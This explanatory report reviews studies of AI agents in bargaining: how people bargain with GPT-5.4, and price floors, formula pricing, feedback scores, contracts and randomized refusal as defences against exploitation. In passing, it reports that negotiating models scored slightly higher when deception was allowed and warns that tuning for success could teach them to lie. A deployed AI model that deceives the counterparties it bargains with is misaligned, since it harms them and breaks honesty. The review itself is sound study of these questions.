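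Both experiments are also limited as guides to markets because all the strategies in a population came from the same model, whereas a real market would mix models. Zúñiga Bolívar used one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and a different set might have given different results. He also mentions later work by Willis's group, in which hundreds of agents spread by cultural evolution and newer models led to worse outcomes for the agents as a group.

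### Do people press machines harder than people?

Many agents will bargain with people as well as with other agents. If people are greedier with machines than with each other, agents will meet more hard bargainers than competition among agents alone would produce. In the illustration, accommodating agents have an advantage over strict ones of $3h$ units per meeting, where $h$ is the share of hard partners. Raising that share from 20% to 30% increases the advantage from 0.6 to 0.9 units, which would give owners more reason to choose agents that yield.

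Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, who divided 100 points in ten rounds of an alternating-offer game. In each round, player 1 made an offer, player 2 could reject it and make a counteroffer, and player 1 could reject that and make a final offer. Each delay cut player 1's payoff to 60% of its value and player 2's to 40%. A third of the participants played each other, and the rest played GPT-5.4.

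These rules strongly favour player 1. In the last stage, a player 2 who cared only about points would accept almost nothing, so player 1 could expect nearly 100. In the second stage, player 1 would therefore accept 60, leaving player 2 with 40, which is worth 16 in the first stage. So a perfectly selfish player 1 would offer 16 and keep 84.

People offered other people an average of 41.7 points out of 100 and offered GPT-5.4 38.2. They proposed an equal split to a person in 27 of 130 opening offers and to GPT-5.4 in only 9. People therefore bargained harder with GPT-5.4, but by about 3.5 points, and they still asked it for far less than they could have. Since there were only 26 people in each group, the size of this gap is uncertain.

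GPT-5.4 almost always opened by offering 40. People accepted 86.0% of its offers below 50, about the same as the 85.3% they accepted from other people.

GPT-5.4 didn't always accommodate either. It rejected 20 of the 117 offers below 50 that it received in this condition, each time making a counteroffer that would have left it with less, after the delay, than the offer it had turned down. But it accepted the other 83%, and most offers to it were in the thirties, which is milder than a demand for 70. The experiment can't show how often it would have refused a partner who never conceded.

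In a third group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid from the earnings of an AI agent in someone else's game. Proposers were no more generous to AI agents, offering 38.3 points on average, but responders accepted the agents' unfair offers more often, 97.6% of the time. Fu and colleagues interpret this as concern for the person who would receive the agent's earnings. But they had told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted out of self-interest.

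The earlier studies that Fu and colleagues review found mixed results. In a repeated ultimatum game, people rejected an AI's unfavourable offers more often than a person's. In another study, people offered less when a language model decided whether to accept. In a third, consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when haggling with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were better informed. When human retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers, most results resembled those of negotiations between people. But the models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

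On this evidence, people add few extra hard bargainers, at least over ten short games in a laboratory. The participants who played with GPT-5.4 knew which model it was and faced it in every round, so they could learn something about what it would accept. But each made the opening offer only about five times. A customer who deals with the same agent every week would have many more chances to test it, and others might read online that it always gives in on the third refusal. The 3.5 points would then be a starting figure, and the share of hard partners would depend mainly on how often the agent had rewarded hard bargaining.

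## What makes a bargainer harder to exploit, and at what cost?

An owner can make an agent less rewarding to bully by restricting what it may accept, setting its prices, giving it better instructions or binding both sides to a contract. The agent can also randomly reject some greedy offers. Most of these defences make the agent lose some deals, and some also make it take more from fair partners.

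### A floor under the deal

The simplest defence is a check that blocks any deal worth less than the outside option. It needs only a few lines of code, and putting it in code is safer than putting it in the prompt, since extra strategic guidance didn't stop Claude Sonnet 3.7 from accepting losses. The check blocks no profitable deals if its figures are right. If the owner could get 40 elsewhere but enters 50 by mistake, the agent loses every sale between 40 and 50.

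A price floor keeps a bargainer from taking a loss, but the bargainer can still give up most of the surplus. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained a system to sell a used car at a price that gave both sides equal gains. The seller's limit was \$12,500 and the buyer's was \$13,500, so the fair price was \$13,000. The seller couldn't see the buyer's limit, so it kept re-estimating the surplus from the gap between the two sides' last offers. On its final turn, it accepted any offer more than \$100 above its limit, and otherwise offered to sell for \$12,600.

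A buyer who knew this could refuse everything until the final turn and pay \$12,600, leaving the seller 10% of the surplus. Shea and Yu prove that this kind of final-turn rule guarantees a deal whenever one is possible and leads to a Nash equilibrium. They add that an equilibrium isn't enough to make a negotiator robust.

### Prices from a formula

An owner can also keep the model from setting prices. Freight brokers hire trucking companies to move other firms' goods. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) designed an automated broker in which a formula sets every price and a language model, if one is used, only puts the offer into words.

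For each load, a pricing system supplies a minimum rate, a target and a maximum. In round $t$ of $T$, the broker offers

$$r_{\min}+\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}(r_{\text{target}}-r_{\min}),\qquad \beta=\frac{c}{100\,s},$$

where $s$ is the gap between target and minimum as a fraction of the minimum, and $c$ is a constant, normally 3. A small $\beta$ means holding firm until late. With a minimum of \$2,000 and a target of \$2,150, $\beta$ is 0.4, and after five of ten rounds the broker has moved 18% of the way to its target. With a target of \$2,020, $\beta$ is 3 and it has moved 79% of the way. The broker therefore concedes quickly when there is little to gain from holding out.

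If the pricing system changes the target during a negotiation, the formula might produce a lower offer than the broker has already made, which carriers would take as bad faith. Suppose the target falls from \$2,060 to \$2,036 after round five, when the broker has offered \$2,030. The new curve gives only \$2,026 for round six. The system instead moves to the first point on the new curve that is at least as high as the last offer, about \$2,031, and continues from there. If the broker has already offered more than the new target, it keeps its last offer.

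Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula against five scripted carriers on invented loads, alongside fixed curves that ignore the size of the gap. The saving in the table is the share the broker kept of the range between the maximum and minimum rates. The last column is the saving multiplied by the deal rate, so failed deals count as zero.

| Broker | Deals closed | Saving in closed deals | Saving per load |
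|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, firm ($c=1$) | 57.5% | 77.5% | 45% |
| Formula, standard ($c=3$) | 65.1% | 69.0% | 45% |
| Formula, soft ($c=6$) | 67.3% | 64.2% | 43% |
| Fixed curve, firm | 66.0% | 72.2% | 48% |
| Fixed curve, steady | 68.4% | 69.1% | 47% |
| Fixed curve, soft | 72.3% | 63.6% | 46% |

A firmer formula saved more in each deal but lost almost exactly enough deals to cancel the gain. All three fixed curves saved slightly more per load than the formula, although they sometimes withdrew offers. Counting a lost load as zero savings favors firm brokers, because a real broker would still have to find another carrier.

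The formula and the language model both saved about 45% per load. GPT-OSS-20B, setting its own prices, closed 69.6% of deals with an average saving of 64.2%, while the formula closed 64.4% with an average saving of 69.0%. The model withdrew an offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average, which its instructions did not forbid.

The two brokers differed most against hard bargainers. With a carrier that barely moved from its opening price, the formula closed 4.4% of deals and the model 32.9%. The carrier walked away unless the broker had come 60% of the way up the range by round eight. The formula never goes above its target, which Nguyen and colleagues had set at the midpoint, so it could hardly ever reach a deal with this carrier unless the target rose during the talks. In effect, it opens by asking for everything and concedes no further than an equal split. The model had instructions to concede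 faster near the deadline because losing a load costs more than paying slightly too much, so its softness was partly deliberate.

Firm bargainers lost fewer deals when the carriers were language models than when they were scripted. When GPT-OSS-20B played carriers with instructions to be hardliners, they settled with the formula in 52.9% of negotiations. An owner who expects to meet mostly AI agents can therefore be firmer than the scripted results imply.

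Nguyen and colleagues argue that carriers can't manipulate the prices with hidden instructions, because the formula doesn't process the text of their messages. But some part of the system still has to read the carrier's price, and none of the experiments included hidden instructions. The researchers also expect that owners can switch language models without affecting the results, but a different experiment with a price schedule makes this doubtful.

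### Feedback on what a deal is worth

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the model a price schedule with letting it set its own prices and giving it a formula for judging them. The paper's benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine simulated markets for products such as cameras, drones and wine. The seller always opens above the buyer's limit. In eight of the markets, both sides may mislead each other, and some of these eight also involve complications such as a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation.

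The prompt gives the buyer this score to maximise:

$$1.01\,\frac{b-p}{b-s}+0.88\,\frac{a-p}{a-s}+1.10\,m.$$

Here $p$ is the price, $b$ the buyer's limit, $s$ the seller's cost, $a$ the asking price, and $m$ measures how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. The first term is the buyer's share of the surplus, and the second is how far the buyer pushed the price down. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit the judgements of crowdworkers who compared pairs of negotiations. The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it is prompted to assume the lowest realistic cost.

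Suppose the buyer's limit is 500, the seller's cost is 400 and the asking price is 550. Buying the right product at 450 scores 2.20. Buying it at 500, which gives the seller the whole surplus, scores 1.40, and a failed negotiation scores zero. A buyer who maximised this score would pay its full limit rather than hold out for 450 if holding out had less than a 64% chance of success. The feedback should improve haggling, but it gives the buyer little reason to walk away from a seller who won't go lower.

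The table shows the deal rate and the buyer's average profit, counting failed deals as zero profit, in markets with a single product. The seller was always DeepSeek-V3.2, instructed to get the highest price possible. The price schedule started at half the buyer's budget and rose steadily to the full budget, while the model wrote the messages.

| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Price schedule | Feedback |
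|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6%, \$22.50 | 50.4%, \$25.10 | 99.1%, \$30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100%, \$14.40 | 12.2%, \$6.30 | 99.8%, \$24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8%, \$6.10 | 67.1%, \$40.60 | 99.8%, \$19.60 |

Feedback raised profits for all three buyers and lost them almost no deals. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much from the schedule as from feedback, despite losing a third of its deals. An owner using Sonnet would choose the schedule if they could buy elsewhere, and feedback if they urgently needed the item.

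Using the same price schedule against the same seller, DeepSeek closed 12% of deals and Sonnet closed 67%. Since the schedule set the prices, the difference must come from what the models wrote or when they accepted or quit. Owners should therefore test each model they might use, even if they leave only the wording to it.

Much of the benefit of feedback seems to come from thinking about the seller's costs. When Oh and colleagues left out the score and only asked a GPT-4o buyer to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility, its average score rose from 1.12 to 1.64, about as much as with the full formula. But understanding the other side doesn't always help. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities gave more away, and requiring them to ask for something in return didn't help. The MERIT prompt may work better because it turns the estimate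 into a lower price to aim for.

The score doesn't account for honesty. In negotiations over a single product, five older models playing the buyer with ordinary prompts averaged 1.20 when the rules didn't mention deception and 1.27 when both sides could deceive. The deal rate hardly changed. Oh and colleagues warn that tuning negotiators to succeed under such rules could teach them to lie, a risk that training for profit also carries.

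### Contracts and mediators

The defences so far change only one of the bargainers, whereas a contract or a mediator changes the game for both. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts and mediators in four games where private gain conflicts with the common good. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

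A mediator achieves the same result without payments. Its plan is public, and each player can let it choose their move. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

Six models played every combination of opponents under each set of rules. They proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

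| Rules | Average payoff | After the population adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners while showing each player's record worked much less well, with averages of 0.23 to 0.32. Mediators did worse than contracts at first because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate.

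Contracts can also create a new way to exploit an accommodating model. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, although that figure is quite uncertain. Two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would get if everyone cooperated. Contracts only move points between players, so the extra points came from other players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although the problem usually disappeared once models that occasionally defected became rare.

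None of the four games is a bargaining game, and the theory behind the mechanisms is less helpful for dividing a surplus. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the mechanisms can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. In the Nash demand game, it is an equilibrium for both players to demand 100 and get nothing. Both would prefer any split to that, even 90–10, so the theorem supports unequal splits as well as equal ones. A hard bargainer that already gets 70 from a partner who yields also has no reason to sign a contract for 50.

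### Refusing some greedy offers

A bargainer that accepts only equal splits makes greed unprofitable, but it gets nothing from a partner who never concedes. A responder can deter greed just as well and lose less by refusing greedy offers only some of the time.

Suppose a proposer offers the responder $x$ out of 100 and would keep $100-x$. If the responder accepts with probability $p(x)$, the proposer expects $p(x)(100-x)$. The proposer could get 50 for certain by offering half, so greed doesn't pay as long as

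$$p(x)\,(100-x)\le 50,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(x)\le\frac{50}{100-x}.$$

For offers of 50 or more, the limit on the acceptance probability is at least 1, so the responder can always accept. For an offer of 30, the limit is $50/70=0.714$. At that probability, the proposer expects 50 and the responder expects $0.714\times30=21.4$, compared with 30 if it always accepted.

| Offer to the responder | Accept at most | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Cost of refusing |
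|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 71% | 50 | 21.4 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 63% | 50 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

When the offer is $x$, the responder loses $x(50-x)/(100-x)$, which peaks at about 8.6 when the offer is near 29. The two sides together lose much more, because 29% of deals fail at an offer of 30.

The responder comes out ahead if the policy leads more than 30% of the proposers who would have offered 30 to offer 50 instead. With outright refusal, more than 60% would have to switch. Both policies only lose money against a program that can't change its offer.

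At the exact limit, a proposer expects the same amount from offering 30 as from offering 50, so the responder should accept slightly less often. In *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) raises the ratio to the power 1.01. The responder then accepts \$4 out of \$10 with probability (5/6)^1.01, or about 83%, and the proposer expects just under the \$5 an even split would give.

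The responder should also draw the random number only once per deal. If it draws again each time the proposer repeats an offer of 30, three attempts succeed 98% of the time and the proposer's expected payoff is about 68, so a refusal has to end the negotiation. It is better to make the draw in ordinary software than in the conversation, where the other side could argue with the result.

### Where the idea came from

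Yudkowsky had already set out the principle in a forum post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Its example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. A program should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its partner 14, because otherwise every partner would offer that deal. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because the partner would have got 12 from a fair deal.

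Yudkowsky asked whether the idea was new. Someone had suggested that Schelling might have said it, but gave no chapter. According to the 2016 page, a similar analysis probably exists in the large literature on ultimatum games. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised the principle by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

People already refuse greedy offers more often than the rule requires. In figures Yudkowsky cites, they accepted 96% of offers of \$5 out of \$10, 79% of offers of \$4, 45% of offers of \$3 and 27% of offers of \$2. A proposer would earn \$4.80 on average by offering half and \$3.15 by offering \$3. People accepted \$2 much more often when they knew the proposer wasn't allowed to offer more, so they seem to react to the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

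### Objections to random refusal

Standard decision theory rejects the rule because, once a proposer has offered 30, turning it down only loses 30. Yudkowsky answers that a proposer who can predict the responder's policy will consider it before making an offer, so the policy affects which offers arrive. This is plausible for an agent with published code or a long record. The objection still holds for an anonymous agent in a single deal, because the proposer can't know that the agent will refuse a greedy offer.

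Accommodating agents elsewhere in the market also weaken the deterrent. If 20% of responders always accept and the rest follow the rule, a proposer who offers 30 earns 54 on average. The rest would have to lower their acceptance rate from 71% to 64% to bring this back to 50. Once accommodators exceed 71% of the market, which is also the threshold at which hard bargainers could invade the equal-split convention, the proposer earns more than 50 even if everyone else always refuses.

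The two sides may also honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks an equal split of 100 is fair and B thinks B deserves 60. If B offers A 40, one deal in six fails under the rule, which leaves B with 50 on average and A with 33.3. In the forum discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed instead giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. A would get 40, B would get 50, and 10 would go to nobody. This is better for A than the rule and no worse for B.

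Without a penalty, B's own share would be 50 whatever it claimed A deserved, so B could cut A's share to nothing without losing anything itself. A commenter called players who would do this "pirates". The slight penalty in Yudkowsky's version gives them a reason to offer a fair split, but it also makes more deals between honest partners fail.

### Firm with bullies, harsh with everyone?

Random refusal does not hurt a partner who offers half or more. The freight formula does not protect cooperative carriers in this way, because it concedes on a schedule whatever the carrier does. It kept 81% of the range against the most cooperative carrier, with 89% at its firmest setting and 77% at its softest. The firmest setting closed only 1.8% of deals with the hardliner, so firmness benefited the formula's owner mainly at the expense of the carriers that gave way most easily.

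Feedback in AgoraBench has a similar side effect. With feedback, GPT-5.1 earned \$8 more per negotiation at almost the same deal rate, which means it paid sellers less. The benchmark doesn't distinguish sellers who asked for a fair price from those who didn't, so it can't show whether the buyer pressed both equally.

Even random refusal can punish a fair partner when costs are private. Suppose a buyer values an item at 60, believes it cost the seller 40, and is offered a price of 58. The seller seems to want 90% of the surplus, so the buyer walks away 44% of the time. If the item actually cost 57, the seller was asking for only a third of the surplus. A seller can also benefit by overstating its cost, since a buyer who believes the claim may think 58 splits the surplus equally and always accept it.
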